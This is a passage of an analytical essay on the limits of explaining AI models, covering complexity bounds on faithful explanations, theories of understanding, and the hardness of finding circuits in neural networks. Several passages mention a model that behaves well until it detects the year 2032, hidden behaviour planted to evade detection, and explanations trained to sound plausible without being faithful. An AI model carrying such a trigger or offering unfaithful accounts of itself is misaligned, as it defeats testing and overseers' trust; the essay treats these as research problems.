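The theorem Rao cites for this claim doesn't support it. The theorem sets a minimum for the largest disagreement between the explanation and the model, but that minimum is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, and it doesn't grow with the model's complexity. For a yes/no decision, it means the explanation is wrong about at least one possible applicant. For a model whose score can be any number, the minimum is zero.

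It does follow that a law can't require explanations of every model to be both short and exactly right for every input. Few laws require that much. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contain a contradiction, but the article requires "sufficient transparency", which need not mean a complete explanation. Rao also advises regulators to specify how much error they will accept and for what purpose, with stricter limits for riskier uses. This advice doesn't depend on the flawed step.

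### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang offer the strongest argument, which also takes the model's performance into account. They first show why the Kolmogorov complexity of the correct probabilities is a poor guide to how long an explanation must be.

Suppose a simple rule gives a probability to every possible output, and we then move a tiny amount of probability to one output whose shortest description is a million bits long. An exact description of the new probabilities needs about a million bits, because anyone who had it could find that output by comparing the new probabilities with the old ones. Yet a model that uses the old rule predicts almost as well as one that uses the new probabilities. A model can therefore be extremely close to perfect and have a short, complete explanation, even if the exact probabilities are enormously complex.

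To avoid this problem, Suzuki and Wang measure the complexity of individual outputs. They prove that the following four conditions conflict:

- **The environment is complex.** Even the shortest program that produces the right output from the input is long.
- **The model performs well.** It gives the right outputs a high probability.
- **The explanation is interpretable.** For this, it must at least be short.
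- **The explanation is completely faithful.** A fixed program can use it to calculate the model's output probabilities to any precision.

Let x be an input and y the right output, and let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to y. Let C(y|x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces y when given x. If E is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of the model's probabilities for x, then

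E + log₂(1/Q(y|x)) + 2 log₂(E + 1) ≥ C(y|x) − constant

The constant is the same for every model, input and output. The second term is larger when the model gives the right output a lower probability. It is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits for 1/1,024. Suzuki and Wang also prove the inequality for averages over many inputs and outputs. An explanation of the whole model also explains its probabilities for each input, so it must be at least as long as the shortest explanation of those probabilities, apart from a constant.

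The proof uses the model's probabilities to compress the right output. We divide a line of length 1 into one segment for each possible output, with each segment as long as that output's probability. We can then identify an output by giving the binary digits of a point inside its segment. Shorter segments need more digits, so an output with probability 1/1,024 takes about ten, plus a few to avoid ambiguity.

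Anyone who has the explanation can calculate where the segments are and use the digits to recover the output. So the explanation, the digits and a fixed decoding program together form a program that produces y from x. By definition, that program can't be shorter than C(y|x). The term 2 log₂(E + 1) accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the digits begin.

### When the inequality bites

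Suppose a prompt asks a model to recite a particular published table of a million random bits. The shortest program that produces the table is about a million bits long. Ignoring the small terms, the inequality gives these results:

| Model | Surprise in bits | Minimum length of explanation in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Recites the whole table | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Knows half the table and guesses the rest | 500,000 | 500,000 |
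| Guesses every bit | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The first model's explanation must in effect contain the table, which takes about 143,000 characters at seven bits per character. The third model has a very short explanation, "it guesses", but performs badly.

In the lender's case, an explanation of almost any length satisfies the inequality. A decision is a single bit, and "print yes" or "print no" is a very short program, so C(y|x) never exceeds a small constant, whoever the applicant is. This is true even if the lender's decisions come from a huge random table, a case where Rao's theorem does require a long explanation.

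Longer outputs have a similar limit. The program "print the following text" can produce any answer, so C(y|x) is at most slightly more than the answer's length. If a chatbot's longest answer has 10,000 characters, the inequality can't require an explanation much longer than that, and people can easily read that much.

But the inequality becomes much more powerful if we treat a long list of questions as one input and the list of answers as one output. A complete explanation of the chatbot also explains its answers to the list, because a program can apply the explanation to one question at a time. Suppose the chatbot reliably answers a million unrelated questions, and each answer contains 20 bits of information that no short program could work out from the questions or the other answers. A complete explanation then needs about 20 million bits. Reading it would take more than 40 hours at 238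 words per minute, the speed that Suzuki and Wang cite.

The best reason to think that large language models have no short and complete explanation is that they store a great many facts, and a complete explanation has to include all of them.

### When the complexity is only chance

A prompt could instead ask for a million coin tosses. A typical sequence of tosses has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits. The best possible model gives every sequence the same probability, 2^−1,000,000, so the surprise of each sequence is also a million bits. The two cancel out, so the inequality allows an explanation of almost no length. The explanation "Each toss is heads with probability 1/2" is short and completely faithful.

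No model could do better at this task, and the environment is complex by Suzuki and Wang's measure. The theorem still holds, because its second condition requires the surprise to be low, not just as low as possible. But the example shows that a complex environment doesn't by itself make a long explanation necessary, because only complexity that a good model can predict has this effect.

Real text contains both kinds. The exact wording of an email is partly a matter of chance, but the names and dates in it usually aren't. Suzuki and Wang recognise the difficulty. If we replace the complexity of the outputs with their entropy, which is the average surprise that even a perfect model can't avoid, the inequality no longer constrains the explanation's length. They prove that complexity can exceed entropy by any amount, using a fixed, incompressible output much like the table of random bits.

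Nobody can calculate how large this difference is for human language. Suzuki and Wang instead cite the fact that computers wrote poor text until large language models arrived, which suggests that no short program can write well. They call this a hypothesis that future progress in AI will test. The history is evidence for it, but covers only the programs that people thought of or could find.

### Does a long explanation have to be unreadable?

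Suzuki and Wang's premise that an interpretable explanation must be short clearly rules out files of weights. A small language model with 7 billion weights takes up 28 billion bits even if each weight is stored in four bits. A person who read without stopping could get through about 4 billion bits a year, so the file would take about seven years to read. It would also be far too long to memorise, since the record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

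However, the theorem doesn't show that the shortest complete explanation is nearly as long as the weights. People can also understand some long texts without reading all of them. An encyclopedia is far too long to memorise, but a reader can learn how it is organised and look up any entry. A complete explanation of a language model might likewise be a fairly short account of how the model combines facts, followed by an enormous list of the facts.

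Suzuki and Wang consider a related objection, that a long explanation could be easy to understand if it were very regular. They answer that any regular explanation has a short equivalent. This is right, but it doesn't apply to the list of facts, which is long because the facts are irregular. The theorem can't establish whether trained networks keep their facts and methods separate enough for such an explanation.

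### Adding the internal values

Suzuki and Wang's inequality also covers mechanistic explanations if we count the network's internal values as part of its output.

This can turn an empty bound into a strong one. If the lender's network computes 10,000 internal numbers of 16 bits each, the extended output has 160,001 bits instead of one. If the network has no randomness, the input completely determines these internal values, so an exact model of the network predicts them perfectly. But they can still add as many as 160,000 bits of complexity, in which case a completely faithful explanation must be about that long.

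The extension also shifts the theorem from the complexity of the world to the complexity of a particular network. The world determines whether an applicant will repay a loan, but it doesn't determine the correct internal values for a lender's network. That network may be needlessly complicated, and a simpler one might make equally good decisions and have a much shorter mechanistic explanation.

The extended theorem applies only to explanations that reproduce every internal value the theorem includes. Most mechanistic interpretability researchers don't attempt this. In causal abstraction, an explanation can omit some units and treat different internal values as equivalent. A short algorithm can therefore describe some variables correctly while leaving out most of what the network computes.

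### What the length theorems rule out

Rao's theorem and the Suzuki–Wang inequality limit explanations that are both short and perfectly faithful. Neither rules out a short explanation that is approximately right, or one that is exactly right about part of the model's behaviour. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts that matter for a given application, and designing AI governance on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete. Another option is to replace the model with a simpler one that has a complete explanation, though it may perform worse.

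Both results also rely on Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores how long a program takes to run. Suzuki and Wang list this as a limitation of their work. A program for perfect chess could be very short, since it only has to search every continuation to the end of the game and choose the best move. By this measure, a perfect chess player is simple, and "it plays the move that a complete search would choose" is a short and completely faithful explanation. But no computer could finish the search, so nobody could use the explanation to predict the next move. A much longer explanation, full of rules of thumb and exceptions, might predict most moves quickly.

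## The case that a computable explanation can be uninformative

An explanation can be quick to run and exactly true but still uninformative. Suppose a lender uses a network that rejects an applicant who has an income, a debt and no guarantor. When the applicant asks why, the lender sends a copy of the network. The applicant can use it to correctly predict the lender's decision about anyone, but running it on their own details only returns "reject" again, without giving a reason.

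A full trace of that run would accurately list every calculation behind the rejection, but it wouldn't separate the facts that decided the outcome from those that made no difference. Researchers faced a similar problem before neural networks became dominant. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could list the rules behind a recommendation. Such a list shows which steps a program took, but not why anyone thought those steps were a good idea. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) describes how William Swartout's later XPLAIN system also stored design knowledge, which allowed it to produce explanations of strategy.

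Compressing a copy of an AI system, as a zip file does, doesn't make it any clearer, and more sophisticated compression has had similar results. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) discusses methods that shrink a network while keeping most of its accuracy. At the time, researchers couldn't readily get networks that classify photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't understand the shrunken networks either.

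The lookup table for loans is short, complete and easy to read, but a rejected applicant finds only a row that ends in "reject". By comparing this row with others, the applicant could discover that a guarantor would have changed the decision, but they would have had to work out that explanation themselves. If a lender asked 300 questions, the table would be far too long for anyone to find the overall rule this way.

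### Whose question is it?

One diagnosis is that an explanation has to answer someone's why-question. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that a theory of explanation is essentially a theory of why-questions, and that context determines which answers are relevant.

For example, the rejected applicant might mean "Why did you reject me and not my sister, who also has an income and no guarantor?" The answer is that the applicant has a debt and the sister doesn't. Or the applicant might mean "Why did you reject me and not my colleague, who also has an income and a debt?" Then the answer is that the colleague has a guarantor. Both answers are true, but each is useless as a reply to the other question, and the lender would send the same file of weights in response to both.

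*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes non-pragmatic theories, in which an explanation is the correct answer to a question, from pragmatic theories, in which it is a good answer for a particular audience. The paper favors pragmatic theories for AI because the point of explaining an AI system is to help its users understand it, but it aims for a version that isn't too subjective.

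Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon warned that a purely pragmatic theory could let anything count as an explanation. An applicant who believes in astrology might be satisfied to hear that Mars was in the wrong place. A pragmatist can add constraints to exclude such answers, but then something other than context helps determine what counts as an explanation.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, traditional theories can easily accept that people want different things explained, and are in trouble only if people's interests still affect what counts as an explanation after the question is fully specified. The loan example shows only that people want different things explained, because once the applicant has mentioned the sister, the debt is the right answer whoever is asking.

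The objection also applies more to the copy than to computable explanations in general. An algorithm can find a counterfactual explanation, such as "with a guarantor, you would have got the loan", which answers one of these questions directly.

### Knowing an explanation by rote

Other philosophers attribute the problem to the reader. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) uses the term "simple view" for the idea that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. Strevens argues that people can believe and even know a correct explanation without grasping it.

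When a block slides down a frictionless slope, gravity pulls it straight down and the slope pushes on it at right angles to the surface. The two forces add up to a force along the slope. A physics student might learn by rote to draw the second force, and answer every exam question about slopes correctly, without knowing why the force belongs there. Such a student still lacks something, which Strevens thinks is the ability to recognise forces of this kind. Students without this ability tend to leave such forces out of other problems or draw them in the wrong places.

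Someone with a copy of a network can calculate what it computes without understanding what the result means. One small loan network, for example, computes max(0, debt − guarantor). A reader could calculate this number correctly for every applicant without noticing that it picks out those with debt and no guarantor. That reader would probably not recognise the same idea in another lender's network.

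Henk de Regt holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation, according to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The short loan formula meets this standard, since people can see at a glance that a guarantor won't help an applicant who has no income. If an explanation has a billion weights, readers have to calculate almost all of its consequences.

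De Regt doesn't require every theory to be intelligible in this way, and what scientists can recognise depends on their skills. The reviewer also worries that de Regt's conditions for understanding are too weak, because apart from an intelligible theory they require only that an explanation be consistent and fit the observations. A just-so story might do both, so an explanation that people find easy to use may still describe the wrong mechanism.

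Some philosophers would give up some truth to gain understanding. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that people can't understand a network's decisions by examining its weights, structure and training data. Páez recommends simpler models that approximate the network, and compares them to scientists' idealisations. Sarkar, in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, likewise writes that a model can be useful even when both it and its explanation are incorrect.

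The rule "approve anyone with an income" is an explanation of this kind, and it conveys the lender's policy faster than the table does. But it gives the wrong result for one type of applicant, and the person who asked for an explanation is of that type.

### The recipe for a network

Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking at how people make a network instead of what it has learned. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students routinely learn to understand such code. After training, the network has millions of weights, and in 2019 Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how it worked.

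They explain this difference by the amount of detail in the world. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but three rules are enough to avoid ever losing. In Go, any small set of rules leaves out a lot that would improve a player's game. Recognising everyday objects may be even harder to reduce to rules. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, facts that no one could work out from a general principle. A network that matches people's knowledge has to store a vast number of such facts.

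The training data contain these facts too, so Lillicrap and Kording don't claim that people could understand the data. Even if someone read out every label and described every picture, a listener wouldn't take it all in. People can understand the network's architecture, the measure of error that training reduces, and the rule for adjusting the weights. Lillicrap and Kording say these are far more useful than the weights to someone who wants to change the system or build another.

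This is a good argument about what engineers need, but the rejected applicant needs to know why this network rejected them. The training code can't show that, because the same code would produce a different network from different loan records. The code also wouldn't show an engineer whether the network had learned the short formula or the expanded one.

Lillicrap and Kording also accept that researchers may one day find a compact way to describe trained networks. They say a useful one would let people write a powerful network without training it. Researchers later did this for one small part of an image network by setting the weights of a curve detector by hand.

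### When the missing fact is outside the network

Even a perfect explanation of a network can leave out what its users most need to know. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. Presumably, doctors had treated these patients more aggressively, so more of them survived. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma might get less care and die.

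Someone could know every weight in this model and every step of its computation without learning about the aggressive treatment, because that is a fact about the hospital.

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to represent, is what usually prevents scientists from using neural networks to understand the world.

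The idea is easiest to see in a fully transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin when fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated, even with this low threshold. It makes no difference whether someone runs the model on a computer or by hand. To learn why real cities are segregated, researchers needed evidence that people move house for such reasons.

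Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- A network that classifies photographs of moles can help doctors understand why a mole needs a biopsy, because they already know a lot about how skin cancer looks.
- Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from medical records, is less informative. It had trouble predicting diabetes without complications, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors test so many people for diabetes at routine check-ups. The network may partly be tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.
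- A network that guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs says almost nothing about the origins of sexual orientation. Its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also relied on grooming and on how people pose for such pictures.

Since the networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that the difference in what we can learn from them comes from the link. Sullivan grants that opacity can prevent people from understanding a network itself.

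The comparison shows that the link matters, but it can't show that the networks' internals don't matter, because all three networks are opaque. Schelling's model is also a generous comparison for Deep Patient, because anyone can state Schelling's rule in a sentence and nobody can state Deep Patient's. In the pneumonia case, somebody had to notice how the model treated asthma before anyone could look in the hospital for the reason.

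Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues instead that such networks have an empirical connection to the world because they learn from real data. In Jensen's view, scientists lack knowledge of what causes the patterns the network has found, a gap Jensen calls "mechanism uncertainty". On either view, the missing knowledge is about the world, and an explanation of the network would not supply it.

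### Is interpretability the right demand?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether people should ask for interpretability at all. As Erasmus and colleagues summarise her argument, attempts to define interpretability make it seem that the only way to deal with an opaque network is to make it more transparent. There are often other solutions. For example, an auditor who suspects a lender of discrimination could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and compare the decisions.

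In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a similar approach to medicine. Grote considers opacity a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients, or harder for doctors to make good decisions with it. One alternative to explaining the model is reliabilism, which roughly means trusting a method because it reliably gives the right results.

This works when future cases resemble the tests. The pneumonia model could have an excellent record on past patients and still be dangerous, because using it would change how doctors treat people. A model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032 could also test well and still be dangerous. Krishnan's argument is therefore stronger for questions people already know how to test, such as the auditor's, than for failures nobody has thought of. Erasmus and colleagues find the claim about other solutions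 compelling, but don't think it makes defining interpretability pointless.

### Explained but not understood

Erasmus and colleagues accept a list of a network's weights as part of an explanation even if nobody understands it. Their general reply to arguments from understanding is that an explanation doesn't always produce understanding, even if understanding requires an explanation, as most philosophers who study it agree. People often learn to explain something before they understand it, as Strevens's physics student did.

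They argue that complexity doesn't stop something from being an explanation, and they apply this argument to four standard accounts of explanation, based on deduction (Hempel and Oppenheim's account), statistics, causal processes and mechanisms.

The deductive account gives the least support to the claim that a trace is an explanation. We can deduce from the loan formula and a person's approval that the person has an income, but the approval doesn't explain the income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes such cases to show that deduction from a law isn't enough for an explanation. The causal accounts avoid this problem because a trace follows the computation from causes to effects, which is the best reason to call a trace an explanation, if it is one.

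Erasmus and colleagues admit that their view counts many bad explanations as explanations. For example, a deduction of why salt dissolved would still count if someone added that the salt was under a spell.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a compressed description as an explanation only if it helps people understand. So the best explanation depends partly on its readers, including the concepts they already have and what they want to do. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept less precision than someone who has to guarantee its safety. But the explanation must match the model's computation, whatever its readers prefer.

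ARC, by contrast, requires only that an algorithm can use the explanation. None of the three positions implies that sending the applicant a copy of the network helped.

### What a copy can and can't do

A more practical approach is to test what people can do with an explanation. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* proposes roughly measuring how much someone understands by the range and precision of their predictions, including predictions about hypothetical situations. A good explanation should therefore help people predict new cases and the effects of interventions, and answer questions its author did not anticipate.

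Suppose that the network with 300 questions really does run the short loan formula and ignores the other 297 answers. Somebody unexpectedly asks whether it ever approves a person without an income. Four candidate explanations would perform as follows:

| Explanation | Predicts new decisions | Predicts the effects of internal changes | Quickly answers the unexpected question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of one run | no | no | no |
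| Lookup table, if one could exist | yes | no | no |
| Copy of the network | yes | yes | no |
| Short formula | yes | yes, for the steps it describes | yes |

The copy does perfectly on the first two tests, better than most human-readable explanations. With unlimited time it would also pass the third, because its owner could run it on all 2^299 possible applicants without an income. A verifier might prove the answer from the weights much sooner, but then the explanation would be the proof rather than the copy.

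So these tests exclude the copy only if they also limit how much work readers may do. Several proposals include such a limit. De Regt's criterion rules out exact calculation. ARC allows its estimator about as much time as random sampling would take. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a test that a model passes if a person could step through all of its calculations in a reasonable time. Long lists of rules and deep decision trees, which people often call interpretable, can fail this test, while a small neural network might pass.

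This suggests that an explanation is informative about a question if it lets the reader answer the question with less work than running the model. The short formula easily meets this standard, but a copy of the model never can, because using the copy means running the model.

Understanding involves more than saving work. An experienced loan officer might predict the network's decisions instantly without being able to say how. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* says that scientific understanding requires the ability to communicate what one knows. The student who learned physics by rote also answers quickly, and only an unfamiliar problem would reveal what the student doesn't understand.

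### Do explanations help their readers?

Whether a particular explanation helps people is an empirical question. Erasmus and colleagues cite studies in which short rule lists and linear models with few features did well with human readers. They also note that some researchers see little reason to assume that such models are easier to understand than neural networks.

The explanations that language models write about themselves have a worse record. The test with eagles and penguins showed that a plausible explanation may not help people predict a model's answers, so readers' approval of an explanation is poor evidence that they learned anything about the model.

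An explanation can suit its reader perfectly and still be false about the model. This matters more as AI systems write more of the explanations. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* treats explanations as relative to their audience, so a good one suits the recipient's background and goals. Generative AI can rewrite the same material for a doctor or for a patient.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a system in which one model chose actions and a second model produced sentences to explain them. The researchers trained the second model to imitate explanations that human players had given. This training rewards sentences that sound like a human player's reasons, whether or not they describe how the first model chose its actions.

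AI agents can also read explanations. They can get through far more text than people can, so an explanation that is too long for any person might still save an agent a lot of work. Lillicrap and Kording mention that future AI systems might understand networks that people never can.

Strevens and de Regt describe understanding in terms of abilities, which can be tested in a program even if it seems odd to say that a program "grasps" an explanation. Researchers could give an agent an explanation of the lender's network and ask it to predict decisions about new applicants and the effects of changing the network's internal values. They would have to withhold the network, since an agent that could run a copy would predict everything correctly without reading the explanation. They would also need to test the same agent without the explanation, because an agent that knows how lenders usually behave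 could guess many of the decisions.

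## Does worst-case difficulty apply to the networks we train?

An explanation can be short, true and useful but still take too long to find. Computer scientists have proved that for several kinds of explanation, any algorithm that works for every neural network must be impractically slow on some of them, unless a very widely held belief about computation is false. Researchers disagree about whether the networks people actually train are among the slow cases.

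### Four levels of difficulty

Suppose again that a lender's network takes 300 yes/no answers. The following questions about it are of increasing difficulty:

- "Does the network approve this applicant?" One run answers this, so the question belongs to P, the class of tractable yes/no questions.
- "Does the network ever approve someone without an income?" Finding such an applicant may be hard, but anyone can check one in a single run. Questions whose "yes" answers have a proof that is quick to check form the class NP.
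- "Are an income and no debt sufficient for approval?" Here a "no" is quick to prove, since one rejected applicant with an income and no debt refutes the claim. Such questions form the class coNP.
- "Are there five features that are sufficient for this decision?" Naming the five features doesn't settle the matter, because someone must still confirm that every applicant who shares them gets the same decision. This question belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of classes that starts with P, NP and coNP.

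A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in the class. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no complete problem for NP, coNP or the second level of the polynomial hierarchy has a fast algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

### The cost of a sufficient reason

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared decision diagrams, linear models and neural networks. A decision diagram is a flow chart that tests each feature at most once on any route. A linear model adds up points and compares the total with a threshold. The neural networks are multilayer perceptrons that use the activation function max(0, x).

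| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features alter the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | P | complete for the second level |
| How many inputs with these features get a "yes"? | tractable | #P-complete | #P-complete |

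The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, which researchers believe are harder still.

The loan model shows why linear models are easy. It is equivalent to giving 2 points for an income, 1 for having no debt and 1 for a guarantor, and approving anyone with at least 3 points. To find the smallest sufficient reason for an approval, we add the applicant's features, starting with those that contribute the most points, until they guarantee 3 points even if we assume the worst about the rest. Income alone guarantees only 2 points, but income and no debt guarantee 3. With 300 features, this still takes only sorting and adding.

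We can turn any logical formula into a neural network. The unit max(0, income + guarantor − 1), from one of the two small loan networks, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND, and max(0, 1 − x) computes NOT. By combining such units, we can build a network that approves exactly those applicants who make the formula true. If the network rejects some applicant, we can ask whether the empty set of features is a sufficient reason for that rejection. It is sufficient only if the network rejects everybody, which means that no applicant makes the formula true. A fast way to check sufficient reasons would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether a formula can be made true, which is an NP-complete problem.

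Software can avoid the hardest problem, finding the smallest set, by finding a minimal set instead. With 300 features, this takes about 300 checks rather than a search through all possible sets, though each check is still coNP-complete.

Despite the counting result, random sampling can estimate any network's approval rate to within a percentage point. Barceló and colleagues rule out, under standard assumptions, a fast algorithm for networks that guarantees a small *relative* error. Such an algorithm would have to distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of one in 2^300. ARC's matching sampling principle is consistent with this result because it allows an estimator more time as the required accuracy increases.

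### Transparent models can be hard to explain

Some models people usually call interpretable have the same problem. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) studies decision trees, which are branching flow charts, and decision sets, which are unordered rules with a default answer. The expanded loan formula is a decision set with two rules: approve anyone with an income and no debt, and approve anyone with an income and a guarantor. The default is to reject.

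For a single decision tree, finding a sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped is tractable, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard. For decision sets, even the easier task is coNP-hard, including when every rule has at most three conditions. Each rule is easy to read, but confirming that a feature guarantees approval means showing that the rules together cover every applicant with that feature, which is hard when hundreds of rules overlap. Finding a minimum counterfactual, the smallest change that alters a decision, is also tractable for a tree but NP-hard for a decision set.

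Combining models also makes explanation harder. Many decision trees can vote on each decision, as in the popular random forest method. Finding a sufficient reason is then coNP-hard even if each tree is tiny, because the number of trees is unlimited.

Ordyniak and colleagues also looked for limits that make the problems manageable. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time that grows only moderately with the size of the model, n, even if that time grows very fast with one limited quantity, k. For example, if k is 20 and n is a million, an algorithm that takes 2^k × n steps needs about a trillion steps, which a computer can handle. An algorithm that takes n^k steps would need 10^120.

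Finding explanations for voting trees is fixed-parameter tractable if we limit the number of trees and, in each tree, the number of end points that give the rarer answer. For voting decision sets, it is enough to limit the number of sets and the number of rules in each. The most general result covers logical circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT operations. Finding explanations for a circuit is fixed-parameter tractable if it has few majority votes and a low rank-width, which roughly measures how tangled its wiring is.

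This last result doesn't apply directly to ordinary neural networks. Nearly every unit in them takes a weighted vote among the units before it, so a translation into logic would contain many such votes. But the result shows that it would be useful to find a measurable property of trained networks that limits the computation required.

### Finding circuits

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked the same kind of question about mechanisms. They turned common goals of circuit research into precise problems about multilayer perceptrons, which are also components of the transformers used in language models.

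| Goal | Cost |
|---|---|
| A circuit of at most k neurons that gives the network's output on one input | NP-complete |
| A circuit of at most k neurons that gives the network's output on every input | complete for the second level |
| At most k neurons whose ablation changes the output on one input | NP-complete |
| At most k neurons that, when patched from one input, produce its output on several others | NP-complete |
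| At most k neurons that overlap with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard |
| Neurons that respond to one group of inputs and not to another | tractable |
| A sufficient circuit containing at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it | tractable |

The proof for the first row turns a puzzle about acquaintances into a network. Suppose we want to know whether any ten people in a group of 100 all know each other. The network has a single input unit, which switches on a unit for each person. Each pair of people who know each other also gets a unit. It computes max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the two people's units, so it is on only if both of them are. The output unit turns on if at least 45 pair units are on, 45 being the number of pairs that ten people form.

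Now we ask for a circuit of at most 57 units that still outputs yes. It must contain the input, the output and at least 45 pair units, which leaves room for at most ten people. Ten people can form 45 pairs who know each other only if all ten know each other. A fast algorithm for finding small circuits would therefore find such groups, and finding such groups is an NP-complete problem.

The difficulty comes from having about 17 trillion groups of ten to choose from. Depth and the number of possible inputs don't explain it, because this network has four layers and we ran it on only one input. Adolfi and colleagues prove that limiting the network's depth, the size of its weights and even the size of the circuit doesn't make this problem fixed-parameter tractable. Depth can matter for other questions. Barceló and colleagues show, under further assumptions, that finding small changes to the input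 is harder for some deep networks than for shallower ones.

Finding a nearly smallest circuit is also hard in general. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close as we like in percentage terms. Fast algorithms that make random choices can't reliably find the smallest circuit either.

The last row of the table is tractable because it requires much less. We can put a network's neurons in some order, remove the first half, and test whether the remaining circuit still gives the right output. If it does, we try removing more, and if it doesn't, we try removing fewer. After about ten tests on a network with 1,000 neurons, we have a working circuit that breaks when we remove one particular neuron. Adolfi and colleagues call this circuit quasi-minimal. The other neurons in it may all be superfluous.

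They think this explains the mixed record of popular search methods. ACDC, for example, goes through a network's components one at a time and removes each one if doing so has little effect on the behaviour. It is fast, so it probably can't solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Someone who assumes that such a circuit is the smallest one, or that it works on all inputs because it worked on a few, will sometimes be wrong.

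Another useful problem is manageable if researchers already have a short list of neurons to test. For example, checking whether removing any combination of neurons from a given set of 20 would change an output takes about a million runs, one per combination, however large the rest of the network is.

### Why trained networks might be easier

Mathematicians built the networks in these proofs by converting a difficult puzzle into weights, not by training. The proofs show that every fast algorithm fails on some networks, but they don't show how common those networks are. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their work.

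Logic puzzles give a reason for optimism. Solving them is NP-complete, but programs called SAT solvers work reasonably well on many that arise in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the NP-complete circuit problems into logic puzzles and use these solvers. This approach isn't available for finding circuits that must work on every input, because that problem is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

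*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* argues more generally that learned algorithms are a special class, far from the most cryptic programs possible. It accepts that someone could build a network in which finding a hidden behaviour would be as hard as breaking strong encryption. By analogy, engineers formally verify important software, including versions of the Linux kernel, even though no algorithm can prove the properties of every program.

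There is good reason to expect ordinary training not to produce codes. Training adjusts weights a little at a time, in directions that improve the results. A nearly correct key to a strong code works no better than a wrong one, so training would get no signal that it was approaching the right key. This argument doesn't cover hidden behaviour that someone inserts deliberately. Explaining an ordinarily trained network could also still be hard, even if it is not as hard as breaking a code.

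The essay also suggests that explanations may not need to cover every neuron. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking its atoms, because small-scale details affect large-scale behaviour only through a few quantities such as heat and strain. If networks are similar, deception would be a large-scale behaviour, and perhaps only a few such behaviours are active each time a model produces a word. Checking for deception could then take little computation. The essay presents this as a plausible story, but its author doesn't consider any of these stories more than 50% likely.

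Adolfi and colleagues defend studying the worst case because researchers know little about the structure of trained networks. They accept that this structure could make circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Existing search methods often give conflicting results, and often return circuits that are unfaithful or contain unnecessary parts.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A badly designed method can fail on an easy problem, and two methods can disagree simply because they ablate neurons differently. To learn whether the problem itself is hard, researchers need methods that either give a provably correct answer or report that they ran out of time.

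### What verifiers can prove

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper from February 2026, describes such a method. It places the full network and a candidate circuit side by side, gives them the same input, and treats the pair as one larger network. A verifier tries to prove that the relevant outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. The proof covers three test images and every image that differs only slightly from one of them in each pixel. The search removes a part of the circuit only if the proof still succeeds without it.

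The researchers compared this search with the same search using only the three test images. They then used the verifier to check whether each circuit from the second search, which took less computation, also stayed within the tolerance for all the nearby images.

| Network's task | Parts considered | Average time with proofs | Circuits from the cheaper search that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding an aircraft along a runway | 8 filters | 3 minutes | 9.5% |
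| Recognising handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 10 minutes | 19.2% |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 filters | 17 minutes | 27.6% |
| Classifying small photographs | 72 filters | 50 minutes | 46.5% |

A filter is a group of units that respond to the same pattern in different places. The search without proofs took less than a third of a second on average, so adding proofs made it thousands of times slower. But the circuits proven faithful had only about one to three more parts than the unfaithful ones.

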